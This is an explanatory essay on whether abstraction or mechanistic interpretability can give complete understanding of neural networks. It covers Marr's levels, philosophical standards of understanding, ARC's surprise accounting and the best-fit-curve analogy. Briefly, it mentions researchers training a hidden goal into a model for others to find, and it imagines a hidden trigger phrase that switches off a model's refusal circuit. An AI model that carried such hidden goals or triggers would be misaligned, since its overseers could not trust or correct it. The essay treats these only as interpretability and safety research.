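# Can high-level descriptions give a complete understanding of advanced AI systems?

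## What are the two views, and what is there to understand?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. Programmers decide how the calculations connect, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers used in them. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks with billions of these numbers, and their makers can only partly explain how the models arrive at an answer.

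Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever fully explain advanced AI systems, and in what terms. Supporters of the abstraction view think people will understand these systems only through high-level descriptions, much as meteorologists understand the weather without tracing molecules. Supporters of the mechanistic view think people can build up an understanding from a network's internal parts and how they interact.

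### What a trained network consists of

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 2 and −3. Given 4 and 1, it produces 5. Given 1 and 4, it produces −10, which many networks then replace with zero. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while people use the network. The unit's outputs, here 5 and 0, are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for every input.

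*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model does this with text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a long stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. The vector for "bat" may at first contain traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

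Training begins with random weights. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of existing text, a formula called the loss measures how bad the prediction was, and the procedure changes all the weights slightly so that the loss would have been lower. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic version of this step as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

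Here θ(t) is the list of all the weights after t steps and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way. The number η sets how large a step to take. Most of training consists of repeating this update over enormous quantities of text. Developers then train the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers. Nobody writes a rule for solving equations or summarising a contract, yet the finished models do both.

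Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter running a network can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they conclude that the central difficulty is "not opacity, but complexity". Outside researchers can often study only behaviour, because many companies keep the weights and training data of their leading systems private, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Even with full access, nobody has a key to what the numbers mean. A weight of 0.031 may help process a huge range of unrelated texts, and the file doesn't show what it is for. Training gave the weight that value because, in combination with billions of others, it lowered the loss.

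### Five ways to describe the same network

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues cite these figures from experiments by Thomas McCoy and others. There are at least five levels at which one could describe what the network was doing.

The lowest-level description is a record of every multiplication and addition between the question and the reply. It would be exact, and anyone who repeated the arithmetic would get the same wrong answer. It would also have billions of entries, with no reference to letters or counting.

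Features and circuits are one level up. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a topic or a quantity. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one task. A description at this level might identify a pattern that stands for the running total and the parts of the network that update it. Early work on image-recognition networks suggested that single units might stand for things like *red* or *vertical edge*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now suspect that networks spread each feature over many units. They also warn that people use "feature" for both the pattern inside the network and the thing in the world it stands for. The first sense is the relevant one when describing a network's parts.

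Another thing to understand is the algorithm, which is the procedure the model follows, regardless of which parts carry it out. A model might go through the list one letter at a time, or estimate the count from the length of the text. The two procedures could give the same answers on easy lists but would go wrong in different ways on hard ones.

A description at the level of the task, or goal, covers what training pushed the network towards, without describing what happens inside it. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is at this level. Training rewarded the model for predicting likely text, and 30 presumably appears in ordinary writing more often than 29, so the model does better when 30 is the correct answer.

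The last level is character, where one describes a system as one would a person, for example as an eager assistant that would rather give a number than admit it had lost count. Some researchers treat character as a subject in its own right. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind suggests exploring whether models have goals, beliefs or intent. The team also describes a project that began by asking what the "Assistant", the persona a chat model presents to its users, actually is.

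The usual ordering of such levels comes from David Marr, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose book *Vision* (1982) introduces them with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Changing the order of the goods, or sorting them into two piles and paying for each, should not change the total. Returning an item should cancel its price. Mathematically, addition is the only operation that meets these conditions, and none of them refers to a machine. The middle level covers how the register adds. It represents prices as decimal digits, adds the last digits first and carries. The bottom level covers the physical device, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, as a child with a pencil may follow the same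 steps as the register's wires and transistors.

Marr described the three levels as only loosely coupled. Someone can know that a machine adds without knowing its method, and the same method could run on many kinds of hardware. He also thought that one must understand a device at all three levels before claiming to understand it completely.

A neural network's task corresponds to Marr's top level, its algorithm to the middle level and its arithmetic to the bottom one. Features and circuits are harder to place. Ku and colleagues put circuits at the bottom, with the rest of the implementation, and treat the network's representations as part of the algorithm. Features and circuits fit better in an earlier version of the scheme, from *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), which had four levels, with a layer of "mechanisms" such as adders and memories between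 the basic components and the algorithm. Character has no obvious place in either version, since Marr was thinking of devices that solve a definable information-processing problem.

Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand the chips a language model runs on, the software specifies the matrix multiplications, and the training objective is explicit, yet researchers fail to predict many of the model's abilities from these and the training data. On a quick reading of Marr, this knowledge seems to leave nothing to find out, because "the algorithm" can mean two things. Programmers wrote the procedure that runs the network, but the procedure the network uses to count letters came from training and is somewhere in the weights. Ku and colleagues make the same contrast with older AI programs, whose rules people wrote by hand. The biggest gap is therefore at the middle level of Marr's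 scheme, the level of the algorithm, and the two views can be seen as proposals for approaching it from different ends.

*Marr's three levels*, an article in *Minds and Machines*, argues that Marr's use of "level" conflates a change of grain with a change of context. Going from single multiplications to circuits is a change of grain, because it describes the same processes in larger pieces. Going from an algorithm to the task it serves is a change of context, since the purpose of the process lies outside the machine. "High-level description" can refer to either change, and an argument that supports one does not necessarily support the other.

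### Abstraction, analogy and mechanism

Three kinds of description come up again and again in this dispute, and a car engine is enough to tell them apart.

A mechanic might explain the engine by its parts. Fuel burns in a cylinder, the hot gas drives a piston down, and a crankshaft turns the push into rotation, while valves open and close to let fresh air in and exhaust out. This is a mechanistic explanation. The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) applies that definition to neural networks. Philosophers have proposed many other definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* treats Stuart Glennan's, from 1996, as arguably the first of the recent ones. All these definitions involve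 causes. Williams and colleagues stress that a mechanistic explanation shows how a regularity comes about and therefore where one could intervene to change it. If the engine loses power, the mechanic knows which parts to check. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained networks in this way, by working out from the weights and activations which algorithms they run.

The manufacturer's brochure describes the same engine by its power curve, a graph of power against engine speed. The curve is an abstraction that keeps two quantities and discards nearly all the engine's detail. A driver can use it to decide when to change gear, but it doesn't show why power falls at high speed or what a stuck valve would do.

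Someone who had never seen a car might hear that its engine is "like a horse". This is an analogy, a description borrowed from a different system that resembles the engine in some respects. It conveys that the engine pulls loads and needs regular fuel, but it might also lead the listener to expect the engine to tire by evening and recover overnight. An analogy can hold in the respects that prompted it and fail in others, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) says that arguments from analogy generally support their conclusions to varying degrees but don't make them certain.

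Physicists use both analogy and abstraction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ping-pong balls in a lottery machine as an analogue of a gas, and the frictionless plane as a model made by taking properties away. Sánchez-Dorado, in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, objects that a good abstraction does more than take properties away, because it also orders what it keeps and reveals connections that nobody had seen before. Even if she is right, an abstraction such as a power curve still describes the engine itself, while an analogy compares the engine to something else, such as a horse.

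A description can belong to more than one of these kinds. A cutaway drawing of the engine is an abstraction because it omits the bolts, the paint and the composition of the steel, but it is also mechanistic because it shows how the parts drive one another. Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. A biologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger process, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues conclude that no single level of description is uniquely mechanistic. If they are right, "abstraction or mechanism" is a poor way to state the disagreement, and one has to look at what each side proposes.

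### Who holds what

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should treat AI models as complex systems and start with their higher-level characteristics, as meteorologists, biologists and psychologists do in their own fields. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthen or suppress those patterns to change what the model does. They accept looking inside the network but object to making single neurons and circuits the unit of study. They would give mechanistic work fewer resources and plan on the assumption that it will fail, but they don't call for ending it, and they say people should try to understand AI models at some level. Their position is milder than the strict form of the abstraction view, that high-level understanding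 is all there will ever be.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the opposite programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His goal is "to fully understand how neural networks work" by studying their parts. Researchers would find circuits in small models, show by increasingly strict tests that those circuits really account for the behaviour, and use what they learn to move on to larger models. He would like to see an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model and a tiny one by today's standards, from which researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao presents this as a bet, conceding that full understanding might be impossible and that no watertight definition of it exists. He is speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team.

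Nanda's team used to pursue much the same goal but changed course because of the field's record. It now aims for partial understanding and checks it against proxy tasks, concrete problems with a measurable result that stand in for a larger aim. In one example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. The team recommends trying the simplest method first, even if that only means rewording a prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with enough time and money, but it regards this as one bet among several and does not think safety research depends on it.

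These three are answering two different questions. The first is whether a complete understanding of an advanced AI system is possible at all. Gao hopes so, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt it, and Nanda's team is working without waiting for an answer. The second is at which level such an understanding would be found, if there is one: in the circuits, in some coarser description, or only in several descriptions taken together. An answer to the first question does not determine an answer to the second. Simon and colleagues, for instance, are confident that deep learning will get a scientific theory, but they expect it to deal mostly in coarse aggregate statistics and say it should not try to describe everything. Someone else could believe that a system's parts are the right place to look and that nobody will ever fully understand them.

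## What would it mean to understand an AI system completely?

Gao's goal of full understanding has no agreed definition, and philosophers have set very different standards for understanding. Plato and Aristotle reserved the Greek word *episteme* for an exceptionally high achievement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas people today often credit someone with understanding for much less. One could apply at least five standards to a neural network, and two imaginary people help show how they differ.

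A clerk with all of a language model's weights could work out any output by hand. A model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications per token, so at one per second the clerk would take about 32 years to produce the first token. An engineer might instead know the algorithm the model uses to recall facts, but not which facts it has stored. She could explain how the model gets from "the capital of Australia" to an answer, but not whether the answer will be Canberra or Sydney.

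### Every causal detail

The most demanding standard comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, whose *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) describes an ideal text for every fact that someone might want to explain. For an event with ordinary causes, the text includes every node and link in the causal network that led to it, the mechanisms at work, and the derivations of the laws involved, at all levels of analysis. For a language model's answer, it would include the arithmetic, the circuits and the algorithm, and presumably the training that set the weights.

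Everyday explanations are fragments of this text. Someone who hears that a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium learns one central part of the text, but nothing about radioactive decay or how the counter works. Railton counts this as a real but partial explanation, on a scale that ends with the whole text.

In Railton's view, the ideal is to be able, in principle, to produce any part of the text. Nobody could write down the whole text, which would be infinitely long if time is infinitely divisible. Different people can cover different parts, so that a chemist knows how a substance reacts and a cosmologist knows where it came from. Our understanding is incomplete if there are links, at any level, that we couldn't fill in even in principle.

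Neither the clerk nor the engineer understands the model completely. The clerk can fill in every link at the level of arithmetic, but he can't produce the passages about circuits and algorithms, because a list of multiplications doesn't show which of them belong together. Even if he could find the circuits in principle, because the weights determine them, that doesn't seem enough for understanding. By that standard, almost anyone with a copy of the file would understand the model. The engineer has one good passage at the level of the algorithm and very little below it.

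### Knowledge that fits together

*Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp 2015) defines maximal understanding of a phenomenon as knowledge of it that is "fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected". For Kelp, comprehensive knowledge isn't enough, because a person can know all the facts without connecting them. Suppose someone knows that a certain sample turned a strip of blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the sample is an acid, and that the paper turned red because the sample is an acid. That person would normally have a decent understanding of what happened. But if they heard each fact in a different language and haven't yet translated them into one, Kelp thinks they have little or no understanding, and that learning every other fact about the event in the same way wouldn't help, because their beliefs wouldn't support and explain one another as the facts do.

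The clerk is in much the same position with his billion weights. The engineer has the opposite problem, since her knowledge is well connected but leaves out most of what is in the model. Kelp measures lesser degrees of understanding by their distance from the maximum, but *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (Kelp, 2017) gives only a partial rule for deciding who is closer. Roughly, one person understands a thing better than another if she knows everything relevant that the other knows and more, and also grasps all the connections between facts that the other does. The clerk and the engineer each know things that the other doesn't, so this rule can't rank them.

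People rarely need maximal understanding. Kelp thinks we say that someone simply "understands" when they come close enough to it for the context. An eight-year-old may understand human evolution by the standards of a primary school, but not by those of a committee hiring a biology professor.

Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, accept Kelp's general framework but find it too far removed from scientific practice. They add that a person's knowledge of a phenomenon must also fit with that person's beliefs about the rest of the world. They defend using an ideal that may be out of reach because scientists already work with ideals, for example when they ask what a perfect medical study would look like. If they are right, we can't reject a standard of complete understanding just because nobody will ever meet it. The standard could still help people compare two partial explanations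 of the same network, although Kelp's rule is partial and often would not determine which explanation is better.

### Answering any question

A more practical standard is being able to answer any question about the system. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considered several versions of this idea and thought none worked as a goal.

In the first version of complete understanding, one person can answer any question about an AI system without passing it to another system. The commenter called this unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb a lot of that detail, and no human can hold all of it. In the second version, the person can spend a long time on each question and look up only the details relevant to it. The commenter replied that even one perfect answer would still require all the detail, because the person would have to show that no hidden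 structure anywhere in the system invalidates the answer.

Suppose the engineer finds a circuit that makes a model refuse to help with bomb-making, and someone asks her whether the model always refuses. The circuit may work as she thinks, while some other part of the network switches it off whenever the request contains a certain phrase. She can rule this out only by knowing what the rest of the network does. The clerk can work out what the model will do with any single prompt, but he can't answer the question either, because there are far too many prompts to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts that are just ten tokens long.

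Attempts to prove things about networks face the same difficulty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, discusses one attempt in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small network on an algorithmic task and wrote several proofs, each establishing a minimum for its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input, as the clerk would, and gives the best guarantee. The shortest establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used the network's structure gave better guarantees for their length. This is good evidence that knowing how a network works makes it easier to prove things about it.

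ARC nevertheless considers proofs unworkable for large networks. A proof has to cover the worst case for every way the parts might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and this weakens the guarantee. ARC also notes that proving a lack of structure is hard in general. For example, mathematicians expect one in ten of the decimal digits of π to be a 0, but nobody has proved it.

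### Arguments that could turn out to be wrong

Instead of requiring proof, one could accept a defeasible argument, which is a good argument that later discoveries might overturn. For example, nobody has found a pattern in the digits of π, so the best guess is that each digit is equally common, and anyone who did find a pattern would revise the guess. ARC wants to explain neural networks in the same way. Its "heuristic explanations" assume that there is no further structure until someone points some out, and ARC hopes that a thorough enough search will make the conclusion reliable.

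Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. In one image-recognition network, a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron that also detects curves, so it seems reasonable to conclude that the first helps activate the second. Some "anti-curve" neuron might cancel the first one's effect, but researchers assume there isn't one unless they have reason to think otherwise.

Some evidence suggests that heuristic explanation works better than proof. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the small network that Gross and his colleagues had studied. ARC estimated the effects of the stray interactions instead of assuming the worst case, and its accuracy estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

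The commenter under Gao's post was once more optimistic about this fallback, but now thinks it is hard in practice as well as in theory, for two reasons. The first is self-repair. When researchers remove part of a network, later parts may change to make up for the loss, so the missing part looks unimportant. The second is negative heads, which are parts of the attention operation that push against the answer the rest of the network is building up. They are quite similar to the anti-curve neuron that researchers assume away. Researchers can now look for these effects, so defeasible arguments aren't worthless, but the effects make "nobody has found anything that cancels this" weaker evidence than it sounds.

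The commenter also wondered why anyone who had retreated this far would still call the research ambitious, since it would then resemble the pragmatic approach of Nanda's team. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue.

### Replacing the network with its explanation

If an explanation can be wrong, people need a way to decide when it is good enough. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes replacing the part of the model it explains with the explanation itself and checking whether the model still works.

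To test an explanation of features, a researcher writes down when each feature is supposed to be active, calculates activations from that description alone, and feeds them into the model in place of the real ones. For circuits, Gao favours causal scrubbing, in which the researcher swaps activations for ones taken from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model then performs worse, the explanation has missed something. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones. He regards the zero scores as an advantage because they leave a lot of room to measure progress.

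The clerk passes any replacement test perfectly, since his "explanation" is the network itself. The standard therefore needs another condition to exclude him, such as Gao's requirement that humans can understand the features. The engineer's explanation would fail the replacement test, because a model with the right algorithm and no facts would get every factual question wrong. She could fix this by copying the stored facts into a table and attaching it to her algorithm. The model would then perform as well as the original, but it isn't obvious whether she would understand the facts she had copied.

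### Surprise accounting

ARC has a way to decide whether such a table is acceptable. Surprise accounting asks how surprising a phenomenon still is to someone who has the explanation, and it also charges for coincidences within the explanation itself. It measures both in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss, and in general an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The formula is

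total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

A lower total is better. The first term is how many times the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or how many adjustable numbers it contains. The second is how surprising the phenomenon would be to someone who knew only the explanation.

ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate does so if at least one is, and a NOT gate turns TRUE into FALSE and the reverse. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven AND or OR gates arranged as a tree, with NOT gates scattered among them, and both take the same eight inputs. A final OR gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are. ARC compares four explanations of this:

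| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The above, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The above, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, we would treat TRUE and FALSE as equally likely for each output, so specifying that all 256 outputs are TRUE takes 256 bits.

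The second explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. Under this explanation, each TRUE has a probability of 0.75 and carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Stating the explanation takes one bit, because the final gate could equally have been an AND.

The third explanation compares the two halves. The top half has 15 places where a NOT gate could be, each with a counterpart in the bottom half. At each of the eight places nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. At each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. The halves therefore tend to disagree, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs that shrinks by half with each layer of gates, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gate is more likely to receive at least one TRUE when its two inputs tend to disagree, so that probability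 rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Describing the 15 matches adds 15 bits to the total and removes just over 15, so the explanation hardly improves it.

The fourth explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. Stating this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws (for example, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)"), the bottom half is now the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final gate always gives TRUE and no surprise remains.

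The pattern of NOT gates in the third step is half of the correct answer, yet it brought almost no improvement on this measure until someone noticed the other half. If large networks are similar, a researcher could be close to a full explanation of some behaviour and still see very little progress on the measure.

To judge whether a total surprise of 23 bits is good enough, ARC compares it with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon, which can also be measured in bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. ARC built its circuit by filling in the top half at random, making the bottom half its opposite and joining them with an OR. A random circuit would have this structure only if 23 yes-or-no choices all came out right, a chance of about one in 8.4 million, so the construction applied 23 bits of optimisation.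 If the total surprise matches the optimisation, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation. If the surprise is larger, the explanation attributes to luck something the selection process caused. For a trained network, the aim would therefore be a total surprise no larger than the bits of optimisation that selected the model.

The clerk does badly on this measure. His explanation leaves nothing unexplained, but a billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits, and he doesn't use any pattern that might shorten the list. The engineer does much better, even with her copied table. ARC accepts a table of memorised facts as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. That seems right for capital cities, because nobody could work out that Australia's is Canberra from the other facts in the model. Where the model has learned something general, such as how to add, a table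 of sums would have a higher total than an explanation that describes the method.

A perfect score, though, means only that the explanation is complete for one question about the circuit. ARC's 23-bit explanation fully accounts for the fact that the circuit always outputs TRUE. But it leaves out the 21 random choices that went into the top half, so someone who knew only the explanation couldn't name a single gate there. It is also of little use for many other questions.

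### Does understanding require leaving things out?

Some philosophers think completeness is the wrong goal, because people understand a system by simplifying it. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that brain models have become better at prediction and worse at helping scientists understand the brain.

One of her examples comes from devices that read signals in the brain's motor cortex and use them to move a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers could translate the signals with a very simple model, in which each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and its firing rate falls smoothly as the intended direction gets further from the preferred one. The computer then pools the neurons' preferred directions. The model assumes that these directions are spread evenly, which scientists now think is false. The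 error matters when they reconstruct movements from old recordings, but when someone is using the device, the brain compensates for it. Later methods predict movements more accurately, but they make it harder to see what the neurons are doing.

Chirimuuta draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. By this test the clerk understands nothing, because he can only calculate exactly. The engineer might pass, because if she knows that the model looks up facts by name, she can guess without running it that it will confuse two people called John Smith.

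Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik hold that idealisations, descriptions that aren't literally true, often give people more understanding than accurate descriptions do. Elgin's rough definition of understanding, quoted by Kelp, requires the information to be "grounded in fact", but not all of it has to be true. On this view, adding the missing detail to a good simple account could make it worse.

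The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend completeness against this kind of criticism in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They argue that a mechanistic explanation needs to include only what is relevant to the particular contrast one wants to explain, and that more detail improves it only if that detail is relevant. For example, a complete explanation of why GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters so much better than lists of 29 can leave out the parts of the network that handle French grammar, since they probably make no difference to that contrast.

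This reply addresses omission but doesn't settle the dispute about falsehood. The simple model of the motor cortex leaves things out and also makes a claim about preferred directions that scientists believe is wrong. Craver and Kaplan could say the model is useful despite this claim, while Elgin could say it is useful partly because of it. Chirimuuta's examples show that the most accurate models so far have been hard to understand. They don't show that researchers must choose between accuracy and understanding, because researchers could use a simple model to understand the system roughly and a detailed one to check that understanding. Checking matters for safety because a simplification that is harmless in ordinary use might hide the one case in which an AI system behaves dangerously.

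### Three things to specify

Calling someone's understanding "complete" means little unless one also says which questions it covers, how much error it allows and who has it.

An explanation can answer one of these questions perfectly and be useless for the next, as with ARC's circuit. It may also hold for only some inputs. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether researchers might find a good mechanistic explanation for every small region of the data but none that holds for all of it. If so, they could answer any question about a particular kind of text but not say what the network does in general.

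Whether the hidden-structure argument applies depends on how much error we tolerate. The argument is strong against perfect answers but much weaker against an answer that comes with an estimate of how often it will be wrong. New evidence could still overturn that estimate, and someone worried about rare catastrophes would need the error to be extremely small.

The commenter was thinking of understanding by one human, while Railton allowed for understanding by a community in which each person knows a part. ARC hopes to have computers search for heuristic explanations automatically, and the results might be too long for any person to read. Hubert and Malfatti's condition about background beliefs also makes understanding depend on the person, since the same explanation may fit one researcher's beliefs and conflict with another's.

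Under the strictest definition, complete understanding means that one person can answer every question about a large network without error. The commenter is almost certainly right that this won't happen. Gao's replacement tests require only explanations that people can follow and that preserve the model's performance. It is still unknown whether anyone can produce such explanations for an advanced system.

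## What does comparing a neural network to a best-fit curve explain?

People often describe a neural network as a curve fitted to data, like the trend line a spreadsheet draws through a scatter of points. This description covers the whole network without mentioning any of its parts, so it is a good test of how much a high-level description can explain. The comparison is easiest to judge with a curve simple enough to fit by hand.

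### A line through five points

Suppose someone measures the points (1,2), (2,3), (3,5), (4,6) and (5,8) and wants a straight line that passes close to all of them. The usual rule, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical errors. The average of the x values is 3 and the average of the y values is 4.8. To find the slope, one multiplies each point's distance from the average x by its distance from the average y, adds up the products to get 15, and divides by the sum of the squared x distances, which is 10. The slope is therefore 1.5, and the line has to pass through the point of averages, which gives

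y = 1.5x + 0.3

The line misses each point by 0.2 or 0.3. At x = 6 it predicts 9.3.

The prediction of 9.3 depends partly on the data. If the last point had been (5,7), the line would have been y = 1.3x + 0.7 and the prediction 8.5. The fitting rule matters too, since minimising the absolute errors instead of the squared errors gives y = 1.5x + 0.5 and a prediction of 9.5. The choice of a straight line matters most, because a curve with powers of x up to x⁴ can pass through all five points exactly and predicts 17.

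The data, the rule and the kind of curve fully explain the 9.3. One can answer the same question about a neural network by citing its training data, the loss and the procedure that reduces it, and the architecture, or how the units connect. But this answer may be less complete because, unlike a line, a network has a great deal going on inside it.

### Networks made of flat pieces

For many networks the comparison is literally true. Many of them use the kind of unit that replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call it a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and write its operation as max(0, z). Its graph is flat on the left and a rising straight line on the right, with a kink between them. A unit can also add a constant, which training sets along with its other weights, and this moves the kink. Two such units are enough for a small network:

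f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 2)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 2 at x = 2 and then falls, so the graph has three straight pieces. With two inputs the pieces become flat facets, like those of a cut gemstone. Adding layers produces more pieces, but each one stays straight or flat, because applying one straight-line formula to another gives a straight-line formula.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, turned this observation into a general theory, which people now call the spline theory of neural networks. A spline was originally a flexible strip that draughtsmen used to draw smooth curves through points, though the networks' version has kinks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a plain account of the main idea. Take several straight-line formulas and, at each point, use whichever gives the largest value. A ReLU unit does this with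 two formulas, one of which is always zero. A whole network of such units then computes

f(x) = A_k x + b_k, for every input x in region k

where A_k and b_k are fixed numbers that depend on the weights and differ from region to region.

The philosopher David Freeborn gives an example in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). He trained a small network, with three inputs and two layers of 24 units, on 262,144 sample points from a landscape with a central peak, some ripples and a crater. Freeborn gives the network's size as 697 parameters (adjustable numbers), although the layers he lists come to 721. The network learned a recognisable copy of the landscape, made of flat facets. Even a network this small could have up to about 5.4 million facets. Each first-layer unit's kink is a plane, and 24 planes can cut three-dimensional space into as many as 2,325 regions. The second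 layer can then cut each region into up to 2,325 pieces.

A language model's surface isn't made of exactly flat pieces, because attention multiplies activations together, which curves the surface. But the model is still a function fitted to examples, so in that looser sense "fitted curve" is an abstraction of it rather than an analogy.

### Inside and outside the data

The comparison correctly suggests that a network will be most reliable where it has plenty of training data. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5. Its predictions for new points within that range lay on the wave. Further out, towards −15 and 15, its predictions were useless, whereas a formula for a sine wave would have been right everywhere.

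The neuroscientists then changed the data. The points still followed the sine wave in the middle, but they followed an arbitrary wandering path on either side. Retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, the same network predicted new points well throughout, whereas the sine formula would have failed outside the middle. A flexible curve is of little use outside the range of its data, but it can fit data for which nobody has a formula, and Hasson and colleagues argue that most of the real world is like that.

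When each input consists of thousands of numbers, it is harder to say which inputs fall outside the training data. Freeborn describes two answers. One counts an input as outside if it falls beyond the smallest region without dents that contains all the training examples. Balestriero and others showed in 2021 that, with more than about a hundred numbers per input, almost every new input falls outside this region. By that standard, networks extrapolate nearly all the time, often successfully. François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggested instead that natural data lie close to a much thinner surface within the space of possible inputs, and that new inputs usually fall between old ones along that surface. Freeborn thinks both are probably right.

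If so, it is good advice to use a network only on inputs that fall within its training data, but it is hard to know which inputs do. In one of Freeborn's examples, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it was given. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, even though every odd number lies between two even ones.

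### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A fitted curve can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the data arose. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated solar systems under Newton's law of gravity and wrote each one out as a sequence of planet positions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position, using ten million of these sequences. The transformer had 109 million weights and scored above 0.9999, on a measure where 1 is perfect, for solar systems not in its training data.

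Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, because he knew that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law did more, since it gave the force on a planet and explained the ellipses. To find out whether the network had anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula matching a set of numbers. Newton's law is

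F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. On five samples of simulated solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law every time, so the method was capable of finding it.

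The reason is much the same as for the 17 in the first example. Many curves fit the same five points, and you get 9.3 only if you prefer straight lines. Vafa and colleagues use the term "inductive bias" for a learner's preference among the functions that fit its data. They found that the orbit network's bias wasn't towards functions of the masses, positions and velocities that matter in Newton's mechanics. When they trained it on small sets of invented examples, it often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for similar ones.

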